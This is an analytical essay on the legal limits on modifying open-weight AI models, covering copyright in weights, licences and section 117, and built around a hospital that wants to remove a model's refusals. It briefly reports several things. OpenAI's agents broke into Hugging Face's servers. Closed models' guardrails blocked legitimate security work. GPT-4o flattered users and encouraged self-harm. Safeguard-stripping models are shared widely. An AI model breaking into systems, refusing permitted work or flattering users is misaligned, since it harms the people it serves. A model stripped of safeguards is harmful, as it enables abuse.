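# Legal limits on modifying released open-weight AI models

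## What modifying an open-weight model means, and what could forbid it

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has published for anyone to download. Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released such models. Many people who download a model alter it, for example to teach it a new language or a specialist task, or to remove the training that makes it refuse certain requests. No court appears to have decided directly whether they are entitled to do this, so both sides argue from law developed for books, films and ordinary software.

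Suppose a hospital has lawfully downloaded a model and runs it on its own server. Its toxicologists find that the model will not discuss lethal doses, and its engineers want to change that. Do they need anyone's permission, and could the company that made the model or the state stop them?

### What the hospital has downloaded

A model's weights, which make up almost all of the download, are the numerical values, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. There are billions of them, according to *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a plain-language guide from CBS News. A user needs separate software to load and run them, as *Unlocking the Weights*, an alert to business clients from the law firm Cooley, points out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the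 safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most of the models people call "open source" come without their training data or training pipeline. Without these, a user cannot rebuild the model from different data and has to modify the released weights instead.

The usual way to modify an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples so that its weights change. Whoever does this is a modifier, and the result is an altered model.

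Before release, most developers put a model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons or drugs. The effect of that training is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Some developers also supply a separate filter that screens inputs and outputs, but anyone who holds the model can leave the filter off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Safeguard removal is a change to the weights that weakens or deletes the effect of safety training, so it does not include leaving a filter off.

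Safeguard removal and ordinary fine-tuning are harder to separate than those definitions suggest. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that trained a model on its own discharge letters could therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident. That would breach a licence or statute that forbids any weakening, but not one that forbids only deliberate weakening.

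People commonly remove models' safeguards on purpose. CBS News searched for "abliterated", a nickname for models whose refusals have been removed, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found more than 8,000 results. That figure may include repackaged copies of the same altered model, but Casper and colleagues also put the number of text models tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands.

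Developers can do little about this by technical means. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month. They also think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that technical defences can at most make this onerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also rates the available techniques as immature. Control therefore depends more on the law than it does for a closed model, whose developer can monitor users and cut them off.

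### Why people alter models

People modify open-weight models for reasons that range from useful to criminal. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning for languages with little written material online, for regional contexts and for specialised professions that the large closed developers may not serve. A local copy also suits anyone whose data must stay on the premises, such as a hospital. Tse and colleagues name healthcare as one of the fields where people deploy fine-tuned models, partly out of concern that an altered model can end up inside a critical system without anyone tracking it.

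The best-known complaint about needless refusals comes from security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to CBS News, the models' guardrails wrongly classified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. The episode is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for removing safeguards, since an open model may have refused less to begin with.

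Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have tuned other models specifically for malicious tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But a person who can't alter a model can download one that somebody else has altered, which is why Tse and colleagues treat a single modification as enough to reach a large number of users.

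Companies disagree about whether these uses do more good than harm. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, and wrote days later that he thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. This dispute is mainly about whether companies may release weights at all, so a government could accept the letter's position and still forbid particular modifications.

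### Where a prohibition could come from

The hospital needs no special legal right to modify the model unless a rule forbids it, just as the owner of a chair needs no special right to repaint it. Such a rule has to come from a property right, a contract, or a statute or regulation.

A property right such as copyright binds even people who have never dealt with the developer, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Legislation applies whatever the developer wants, so even a developer that welcomes changes to its models cannot give permission to commit a criminal offence. A change that is allowed under one kind of rule may still break another. For example, copyright law might excuse the hospital's changes while the developer still had a claim for breach of contract. Even a secure right to modify would protect the hospital only from legal interference, and would not by itself oblige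 a developer to help or to stop training models to resist tampering.

Copyright has the most detailed rules. Section 106 of the US Copyright Act, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the government's official text, gives the copyright owner a set of exclusive rights, and three of them bear on models:

- Reproduction is the making of copies, meaning material objects that hold the work for "more than transitory duration".
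- Adaptation is the preparing of derivative works, a category that takes in translations, abridgments and any other form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt the original.
- Distribution is the supply of copies to the public, whether the supplier sells them, gives them away, rents them out or lends them.

A person can infringe one of these rights without infringing the others. The congressional report that accompanied the Act gives the example of a printer who makes copies without selling them and a retailer who sells copies without having made any, both of whom infringe. Sections 107 to 122 of the Act limit all of these rights, and one of the limits, fair use, permits some unlicensed uses. Copyright applies in the first place only to original works by a human author, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, and many lawyers doubt that numbers produced by an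 automated training process qualify. The answer may differ in other countries, because protection in each depends on its own law.

The copy, the copyright and the licence are different things, though people often confuse them. Someone who buys a painting owns the canvas and may hang it or sell it, but acquires no right to print posters of it. Under section 202 of the Copyright Act (govinfo), owning an object is distinct from owning the copyright in the work it embodies, and transferring the object does not by itself convey any of the copyright. A licence is permission to do something that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. When a developer gives the same permission to everyone who downloads a model, the licence is nonexclusive, and the Act's definition of a transfer of copyright ownership excludes nonexclusive licences (govinfo).

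The hospital therefore owns the disk but not the copyright, and has whatever permission the model licence gives. It is harder to say whether the hospital also counts as the owner of the copy on that disk or only has a licence to use it. The distinction matters because American law gives owners of copies of computer programs some freedom to adapt them.

A model licence grants permission under copyright, and it may also include promises by the user, such as not to use the model for certain purposes. If weights turn out to have no copyright, the permission is unnecessary and the promises bind only the people who made them.

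What the licences contain varies widely. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026:

| What the model carries | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| An explicit licence of some kind | 85.0% |
| A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
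| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

For most of these models, the developer has already given broad permission to modify, so the hospital has little to dispute with that developer. Disputes are more likely under custom licences. Cooley finds that these typically allow users to modify the weights but may add conditions on commercial use, acceptable use or redistribution. Such conditions may not be binding. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, where the user had no real notice of them.

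If copyright exists in model weights, a developer does not give it up by omitting an explicit licence, as happens with the 15% of models that have none. But the U.S. Copyright Office notes that nonexclusive permission needs no written agreement. A developer who uploads a model for the public to download has arguably given some permission by doing so, though it is unclear how far that permission extends to altering the model.

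The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act place their safety-disclosure duties mainly on models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, which Chae and colleagues give as 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. The hospital's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that, although the model it started from might be above the threshold. A criminal ban on adapting a model to make abuse images needs no such threshold because it depends on the altered model's purpose.

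### Four acts the law may treat differently

"Modifying a model" can describe at least four things, and a person might do only one of them: changing a private copy, running it, publishing the altered model, or publishing a tool that makes such changes.

Copyright law does not exempt changes to a model merely because the copy is private, although such changes look the most innocent and are the hardest to detect. Section 106 limits the distribution right to copies that reach the public, but it puts no such limit on the rights of reproduction and adaptation. Saving an altered set of weights makes a new copy, and probably a derivative work if copyright protects the original at all. The hospital would need the licence or a statutory exception to cover it.

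Running a model, altered or not, is closer to reading a book than to copying one, and section 106 gives no exclusive right over mere use. But a computer runs a model by loading its weights into memory, and this may also count as making a copy if the weights stay there for more than a transitory period. Acceptable use policies are mostly meant to govern running too, since they list the purposes for which people may not use a model.

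Publishing the altered model also involves the distribution right. People can resell a book because the copyright owner's control over distributing a copy ends once the owner sells it or gives it away. That principle helps a modifier very little, because uploading a model creates new copies on other people's machines instead of transferring the modifier's own. A modifier might instead publish only the numerical differences between the old weights and the new. According to the congressional report, an infringing derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original, and it is not obvious that a file of differences does. Open-weight models also spread across borders, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses, so one upload can raise questions under American copyright, European regulation and British criminal law at the same time.

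Publishing a tool is the furthest removed from the developer's work, because software that alters models need not contain anyone's weights. If it contains none, its author has not copied or distributed the developer's work. The author can still be indirectly liable for copyright infringement. Section 106 reserves the right "to do and to authorize" the listed acts, and Congress included "to authorize" to remove any doubt that contributory infringers are liable. The congressional report gives the example of a person who lawfully acquires a film and then makes a business of renting it out for unauthorised public showings. Such a claim requires someone else to infringe, so it fails if the tool's users hold licences that let them modify their models, or if the weights have no copyright. A toolmaker who never accepted the model licence also made no promise that could support a contract claim. These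 questions already affect Heretic, a project that publishes software for removing safeguards and has received a notice from Meta.

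## Whether anyone holds copyright in model weights

A developer can use copyright against the hospital, or against the people behind Heretic, only if it owns a copyright in the weights. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think it probably doesn't. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they argue that weights have no human author and are functional, and that either fact is likely to rule out copyright in the United States.

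Developers have acted as though they hold copyright in model weights. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices, according to Henderson and Lemley, and no judge had to rule on the claim.

### The case against copyright

Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training data better. The developer chooses the data, the network design and the training method, but nobody chooses the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare this with generating text or pictures from a finished model. The U.S. Copyright Office will not register a work unless a human exercised "creative control" over it. When a user asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine determines the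 rhymes, words and structure, so the Office likens the user to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the developer's choices of data and training method are at least as remote from the final numbers as the user's prompt is from the poem.

The leading case on human authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Declining to hear a case leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

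*Thaler* helps Henderson and Lemley less than it might appear to. Thaler claimed no creative contribution, whereas a model developer would claim many. The case establishes that a work needs a human author, but not how much control a person needs to count as the author. Henderson and Lemley rely mainly on the Copyright Office's guidance to answer that question, and a court could decline to follow it.

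Copyright also requires originality. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an ordinary telephone directory wasn't original enough, because a work needs at least a modicum of creativity, however much labour went into it. Spending a fortune on training therefore doesn't make a model's weights original. In September 2026 a federal appeals court applied *Feist* in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a dispute over headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for court opinions. According to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the court called the originality threshold "extremely low" and found that the headnotes met it, because the editors had used judgment in choosing which principles to summarise and how to word them. A developer that could point to similar human choices in its weights would probably meet it too. But those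 choices went into the training process, and it isn't clear that they can be found in the resulting weights.

The argument that model weights are too functional for copyright rests on section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. Courts have long refused to protect the purely functional aspects of software.

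In most of those software cases, though, the defendant had copied one functional element, such as an interface, and written the rest from scratch. Someone who downloads a model copies all of it. An appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying a whole program in object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, is infringement even though people can't read the code. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, while model weights don't translate any human text. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on authorship again. Programs are also functional, and copyright covers them because a person wrote them. If a court found a human author for a set of weights, section 102(b) might not defeat a claim over the complete file.

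### The case for copyright

A developer could argue that model weights are a computer program, which the Copyright Act defines as a set of statements or instructions for use, directly or indirectly, in a computer in order to bring about a certain result. Weights arguably fit this definition because it allows for indirect use, and Henderson and Lemley describe weights as instructions. But classifying weights as a program would not establish that they have an author. The classification would matter more because some of the freedoms the law gives to holders of software apply only to programs.

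Copyright more likely covers the small amount of code that developers release with the weights, because programmers wrote it. But it gives developers little control, because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, the code is simple and users can run the same weights with other software. They think that if a developer deliberately made its weights incompatible with other software, users could lawfully reverse-engineer a substitute for the code. They rely on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found that Google's reuse of a software interface was fair use.

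Another theory is that the model is a compilation. Copyright can cover a creative selection or arrangement of material even if the compiler owns none of it, and developers do select their training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this selection is creative enough. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically, and taking everything on the internet is hardly a selection. They allow that deliberate, individual filtering decisions might qualify, but copyright in the dataset would still have to carry over into the weights. A model is a derivative work of its dataset only if the two are substantially similar, which they rarely are.

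In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) treat training as a form of compression. On this view, the weights are a compressed version of the training data, as a zip file is of the documents inside it, except that much of the detail is lost. By their figures, the training text for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would take up more than 200 times as much space as the weights. Because so much is lost, they think the weights are more likely to be a derivative work of the data than a plain copy. They leave open whether a developer becomes the author of the weights by choosing the data, algorithms and settings.

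A developer would also have reason not to make this argument. Publishers and musicians suing AI companies say that models contain their works, and a developer that claimed copyright by arguing that its weights store its own dataset would help them prove it.

### Whether safety training is the most protectable part

The developer's best chance of holding copyright may lie in the later stages of training, where people are more closely involved. Most of the data in the first stage comes from the web, but for safety training, staff and contractors may write sample refusals, rank a model's draft answers and draw up rules for it to follow. Franceschelli and colleagues say that domain-specific fine-tuning datasets are more likely than web-scale collections to qualify as collective works, because someone has selected the data carefully. If a lawyer's two-line summary of a legal point is original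 enough for copyright, as it was in *ROSS*, a thoughtfully written answer to a suicidal user surely is.

But to claim copyright in the weights on the basis of those examples, the developer would have to show that its staff's wording survives in the model and can be extracted. If the model has only learned to refuse requests about nerve agents, that is a behaviour, and section 102(b) leaves anyone free to copy it. Henderson and Lemley discuss a close parallel, in which researchers gather examples of a political viewpoint and train a model until it tends to express that view. They regard this as no closer to authorship than writing a prompt.

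Stock refusals are often too short for copyright, which doesn't protect brief phrases. Some developers also have other models write and grade the safety training examples, and those examples may have no human author. Safety training is probably still the most likely source of copyrighted expression in a set of weights, but a claim would cover a few passages of text, not the capacity to refuse.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

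To qualify for copyright under European Union law, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026), an article on AI and British copyright law, says this depends on whether the author could stamp the work with a personal touch, and notes that British courts apply the same test.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *BSA* (C-393/09), a 2010 case about the on-screen interface of a computer program, that expression dictated by technical function is not original. Lawyers call this merger, because the idea and its expression can no longer be told apart. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, the lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva argues that merger applies to weights because each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as that number. He thinks this obstacle to copyright is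 harder to overcome than the lack of an author.

The merger doctrine, which denies copyright to expression dictated by function, is a convincing argument against copyright in a single weight but less so for the whole file. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will end with different weights but much the same behaviour, so function alone doesn't dictate the file. However, the differences between the possible files come from chance, so they can't reflect an author's personal touch.

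The EU has another right that requires no author. Directive 96/9 gives the maker of a database 15 years of control over the extraction and reuse of a substantial part of its contents, provided the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The right would suit AI developers well because it rewards investment, which does not earn copyright under *Feist*.

In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (C-203/02), however, the Court of Justice held that money spent on creating material does not count towards the database right, unlike money spent on finding and collecting existing material. It took the same approach to football fixture lists in a companion case. A developer's spending on training looks like spending on creation, because the weights didn't exist before training.

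Sousa e Silva admits that this requirement is hard to satisfy and suggests two ways to meet it. Weights could represent information already in the training data, so that training collects and organises it. Or training could count as investment in presenting the contents, because it structures raw data. The football case weakens the first argument, because the days of the calendar also existed before anyone scheduled matches on them. The second is more promising, but a court would have to accept that billions of numbers no human can interpret count as a presentation of the contents.

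Weights would also have to be a database, which means a collection of independent items that a user can access individually. The Court of Justice has said that such items must be separable without losing their value. Sousa e Silva relies on *Verlag Esterbauer* (C-490/14), in which the court read the definition broadly enough to include a topographical map and considered the value of the extracted items to whoever was interested in them. But a walker can still use a single point from a map to find a church, while nobody can learn anything from a single weight taken from a model.

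If Sousa e Silva is right that the EU database right covers model weights, it could restrict people who modify them. He argues that a model fine-tuned by somebody else could be a derivative database, and that the original maker would control its use for as long as it relied on a substantial part of the original weights. Only makers based in the EU hold this right, so it might help the French developer Mistral but not Meta or DeepSeek.

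British law has a rule that fits weights better than anything in American or EU copyright. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, when a computer generates a work without a human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. For weights, that would presumably be the developer. The rule covers only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, so a court would have to treat the weights as a literary work, a category that includes computer programs. It would also have to explain how a work with no human author can be somebody's own intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to keep, amend or abolish the rule, so it may not last.

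### Copies of other people's works inside the weights

Other people might hold copyright in a model's weights even if the developer does not, because models memorise some of their training data. Franceschelli and colleagues tested Llama 3 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each later word more than 0.9. Nobody could predict those words from their meaning, so the model must have stored the sentence in some form. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on whether memorising a work makes the weights a copy of it, and they apparently disagreed.

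In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German music-rights society GEMA sued over song lyrics that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it didn't matter how the memorisation worked. German law allows copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), but the court held that this exception doesn't cover lasting copies inside a model. HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, records that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed.

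The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still counts as a copy. They found that Suno had infringed copyright by holding the memorised songs in the model in Germany, and separately by offering the model to the public. This judgment can also be appealed.

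Some lawyers think the Munich court misunderstood the technology. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the *OpenAI* judgment stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermines the exception for text and data mining. In an opinion of November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v Google*, an Advocate General of the Court of Justice said the exception generally permits training on works the developer has lawfully accessed, provided their owners have not opted out. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical in that case (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the court, and permission to copy works during training wouldn't necessarily cover copies that remain in the model.

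In the London case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a picture agency sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim over training because it could not show that any of the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had imported. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's pictures and never had.

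The conflict between the London and Munich rulings is narrower than the direct contradiction described in The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Getty never argued that the weights stored its pictures, and the experts on both sides agreed that they didn't do so directly (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The London judge therefore had no disputed evidence of memorisation to assess, whereas the Munich judges had lyrics that the models could reproduce. A British claimant with better evidence might still win without any change in the law.

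Getty's appeal concerns a different question, which is whether a model must contain a copy to be an infringing copy or whether it is enough that infringing copies were used to make it. The trial judge gave permission to appeal partly because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software, according to the law firm Wiggin. The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, and The Legal 500 still described the appeal as current on November 23.

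Both disputes matter to the hospital. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German hospital that stored a model containing memorised lyrics would be storing copies of those lyrics. Saving an altered version would copy them again, and uploading it could count as offering them to the public. Even the most permissive model licence would be no defence, because a developer can't license songs it doesn't own. In the UK, a win for Getty could make businesses liable for importing or possessing a model made with infringing copies, although the claimant would have to show that the business knew or had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy.

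This risk is theoretical so far. The models in the two German cases were not open-weight, and the court held the companies responsible for infringing outputs partly because they had chosen the training data and designed the models. A modifier does neither, which gives the hospital some defence over what the model writes, but less over the copies on its own server. Removing safeguards could also increase the risk. Some developers train their models to decline requests for song lyrics, and the Munich judges considered it significant that a simple prompt could easily produce them. An altered model that recites lyrics on request would be easier to sue over than the original.

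American courts have not settled the question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about authors' books, the court did not analyse whether the model's weights were copies. Taylor Wessing notes that the court found little proof that the model could reproduce the books.

### What follows for modification

If weights have no copyright and contain nobody else's work, the developer can rely only on the licence as a contract. The hospital would own no copyright in its altered model either, because fine-tuning sets the weights automatically, just as the original training did, and a rival could copy the model freely. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, modifiers own their modifications as between themselves and Meta, but a contract can't create a copyright that binds everyone else.

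If copyright covers the weights in full, the hospital would need the licence or a statutory exception both to save an altered version and to upload it. A permissive licence would cover both acts. Under a custom licence, a forbidden modification could infringe copyright, though Henderson and Lemley note that only limits tied directly to the grant of copyright permission can support an infringement claim.

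Copyright might also protect only part of a set of weights. The Copyright Office registered a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, as a compilation but refused protection for the individual pictures, which an AI system had generated. A court might similarly protect only some human-written passages that survive in the weights. Anyone who downloads the whole file copies those passages, so the developer's claim against a downloader would be almost as strong as if it held copyright in all the weights. If the model has been altered, the developer would have to prove that the passages are still there. If they came from safety training, someone who removed the safeguards may have removed the passages too.

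## The right of a copy's owner to adapt software in the United States

Suppose that an American court does find copyright in model weights, and that the licence forbids the change the hospital wants to make. The hospital might still have a right to make it. Under section 117(a) of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a person can copy or adapt a computer program without the copyright owner's permission, or have somebody else do so, on four conditions:

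- The person owns the copy they start from.
- The work is a computer program.
- Making the new copy or adaptation is "an essential step in the utilization" of the program with a machine.
- The person uses the new copy or adaptation "in no other manner".

An adaptation is the original program together with the changes to it, a definition that fits an altered model well. Other parts of section 117 allow backup copies and the copies a computer makes when someone turns it on for repair.

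Congress passed the rule in 1980 on the advice of CONTU, a commission it set up to study copyright and new technology. Loading a program into a computer makes a copy, so customers risked infringing copyright by using software they had paid for. Computers also varied so much that buyers often had to change a program to make it run on their own. CONTU's draft, which the website Digital Law Online reproduces, protected any "rightful possessor" of a copy. Congress changed this to "owner" without explaining why, and courts have disagreed about which possessors the change excludes.

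### Krause's programs

The ruling most helpful to modifiers is *Krause v. Titleserv, Inc* (2005), which Judge Leval wrote for the federal appeals court in New York. William Krause, a consultant, wrote more than 35 programs for Titleserv, a title service agency, between 1986 and 1996. He left while the two sides were still negotiating over the copyright, and told Titleserv that it could keep running the programs exactly as they were. But Titleserv had to edit the source code, the form in which programmers write software, even to add a customer or correct an address. Krause had locked eight of the programs to prevent anyone from recovering their source code. Titleserv's staff broke the lock, changed the programs and kept using them until a new system replaced them.

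The court held that section 117(a) covered all of Titleserv's changes. *The Section 117 Adaptation Defense and Krause v. Titleserv, Inc* (2008), a law review note, lists four kinds: fixing errors, keeping customer data up to date, fitting the programs into a Windows-based system, and adding capabilities that suited Titleserv's business. Only the last was difficult for the judges to decide. They allowed it because CONTU had wanted users to be able to add features that did not harm the copyright owner's interests, and Krause could still use and sell his programs as freely as before.

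Fine-tuning a model on toxicology looks like adding a capability. Krause had forbidden Titleserv to modify his software, but this did not change the result, which also helps the hospital. Titleserv had also broken a digital lock. That did not change the result either, but Congress banned breaking such locks only in 1998, after Titleserv had acted.

### Whether someone who downloads a model owns the copy

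Krause argued that Titleserv had only an oral licence and so did not own its copies. The court considered whether Titleserv had enough of the powers of ownership, rather than whether it held formal title, because title often depends on state law and the same deal might be a sale in one state and a lease in another. Titleserv had paid Krause more than $350,000, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Krause had written the programs for Titleserv's sole benefit, and Titleserv stored them on its servers and could keep them forever or throw them away. Madisonian's *Limiting Software Licenses* (2005), a blog post on the ruling, concludes that a developer cannot escape section 117 just by calling a deal a licence.

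The federal appeals court for California and other western states gives more weight to the developer's wording. In *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), it held that a software user is a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Timothy Vernor had bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, from a firm that should have destroyed them when it upgraded. He resold some on eBay, and Autodesk, the program's developer, accused him of infringement. Autodesk's licence met all three conditions and also banned modification. The firm had therefore never owned its copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor, even though he had never accepted the licence himself. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that got a restricted model from someone else's upload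 and never saw the terms.

Callahan saw no conflict with *Krause*, in which there was no written licence and the client had paid for software made for its sole benefit. But a developer can satisfy the whole *Vernor* test by drafting its licence carefully, whereas *Krause* looks at the arrangement as a whole. The two tests apply to a free download as follows:

| Question | Tightly restrictive licence | MIT or Apache 2.0 licence |
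|---|---|---|
| *Vernor*: does the developer call it a licence? | Yes | Yes |
| *Vernor*: does it significantly restrict transfer? | Yes | No |
| *Vernor*: does it impose notable restrictions on use? | Yes | No |
| *Krause*: did the hospital pay for the copy? | No | No |
| *Krause*: did the developer make it for the hospital? | No | No |
| *Krause*: is it on the hospital's own server? | Yes | Yes |
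| *Krause*: can the hospital keep it indefinitely? | Only while it obeys the licence | Yes |
| *Krause*: can the hospital discard it? | Yes | Yes |

Under the restrictive licence, the hospital is a licensee in California and probably in New York. *Navigating Copyright Act Section 117 in software licensing and litigation* (Mechell and Cohen, 2024) describes a similar case, *4DD Holdings v. United States*, in which a developer accused two government departments of making tens of thousands of unauthorised copies. The court found that the government did not own its copies. The licence reserved ownership of every copy to the developer, banned distribution and required the government to delete the software when the relationship ended. The court contrasted this with three cases, including *Krause*, in which users had paid substantial sums for customised software. Someone who downloads a free model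 has not paid for it or had it customised.

Many custom model licences restrict transfer less than the AutoCAD licence in *Vernor*, which barred customers from passing on even their own disks without consent. Meta calls its Llama 3 licence non-transferable but lets users redistribute the model with the licence attached. A Llama user can therefore argue that the transfer restriction is too weak to meet the *Vernor* test, although Meta's right to demand deletion after a breach counts against ownership, as a similar right did in *4DD*.

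Under an MIT or Apache licence, the hospital probably owns its copy on either test. Someone can own a copy of a program while holding a licence under the copyright, as a federal appeals court observed in *DSC v. Pulse* (1999). But the MIT and Apache licences already permit modification, so the hospital would have little need for section 117.

### Whether weights are a program or data

Section 117 covers only computer programs. A developer that wanted to keep modifiers from relying on it could argue that weights are data, not a program, because separate software reads them much as a music player reads an MP3 file. The Munich court's comparison of Suno's model to an MP3 lends some support to this argument, although that court was deciding what counts as a copy under German law.

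The hospital could reply that a program need not run by itself. Krause's source code did nothing until another program, a compiler, translated it. Weights also differ from a song file, which produces the same song every time, because they determine how the system responds to questions nobody has asked it before. If an engineer wrote all the weights into the software that runs them, the result would plainly be a program and would behave the same way. The hospital seems to have the better argument, since the Copyright Act defines programs to include instructions that a computer uses only indirectly, but no American court appears to have ruled on the question.

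If weights are data, section 117 does not apply to them, and even loading the model into memory would require the developer's permission or some other defence. However, the developer could then no longer use cases such as *Apple v. Franklin*, which protect code because it is a program. It would have to rely on a weaker theory, such as that the weights are a compilation.

### Fine-tuning the model and running it

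Even a hospital that owned its copy would have to show that the change was an essential step in using the model. The strict reading of this requirement comes from *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006), in which the department bought 3,663 licences for a program and installed it on 6,007 computers. Mechell and Cohen explain that the court rejected the department's section 117 defence because the extra copying was for convenience. On that reading, neither fine-tuning nor removing safeguards is essential, because the model already runs without either.

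In *Krause*, the court took the broader view that using a program includes making it useful to its owner. It went further in *Universal Instruments Corp. v. Micro Systems Engineering, Inc.* (2019). Micro Systems, which makes electronics for pacemakers, had bought an automated testing line from Universal. It then hired one of Universal's competitors to extend the line, and the two firms modified Universal's server code to fit. The contract let Micro Systems use, reproduce and display the code but did not mention modifying it. The court held that section 117(a) authorised the modifications anyway. The hospital could likewise rely on the section if it paid a contractor to do the fine-tuning.

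Safeguard removal is a harder case because the developer deliberately trained the model to refuse. CONTU wanted to protect changes that enable "the use for which it was both sold and purchased". A developer would say that it released a model that declines to discuss lethal doses, so discussing them was never part of that use. The hospital would say that it downloaded a general-purpose assistant, which is meant to answer questions like a toxicologist's, so the refusal is a fault. *The Section 117 Adaptation Defense and Krause v. Titleserv, Inc* favours defining the intended use narrowly, to keep the exception from negating the copyright owner's rights.

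The hospital's best answer to that is *Vault v. Quaid* (1988). Vault sold software that stopped people from copying disks, and Quaid loaded that software into a computer's memory to work out how to defeat it. A federal appeals court held that section 117 protected the copy in memory, and it refused to limit the section to uses the copyright owner had intended. But Quaid relied on section 117 to justify loading the program, not changing it, so the case supports safeguard removal only by analogy.

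CONTU also set the condition that changes must not harm the copyright owner's interests. In *Krause*, the test was whether Krause could still market his work. A private change to a free model takes no sales from the developer. The developer may well dislike the altered model's output, but it is doubtful that this harms an interest that copyright protects. On balance, a hospital that owned its copy would have a good argument in New York and a weaker one in California. The argument would not require a respectable purpose, because section 117 has no exception for changes that endanger the public.

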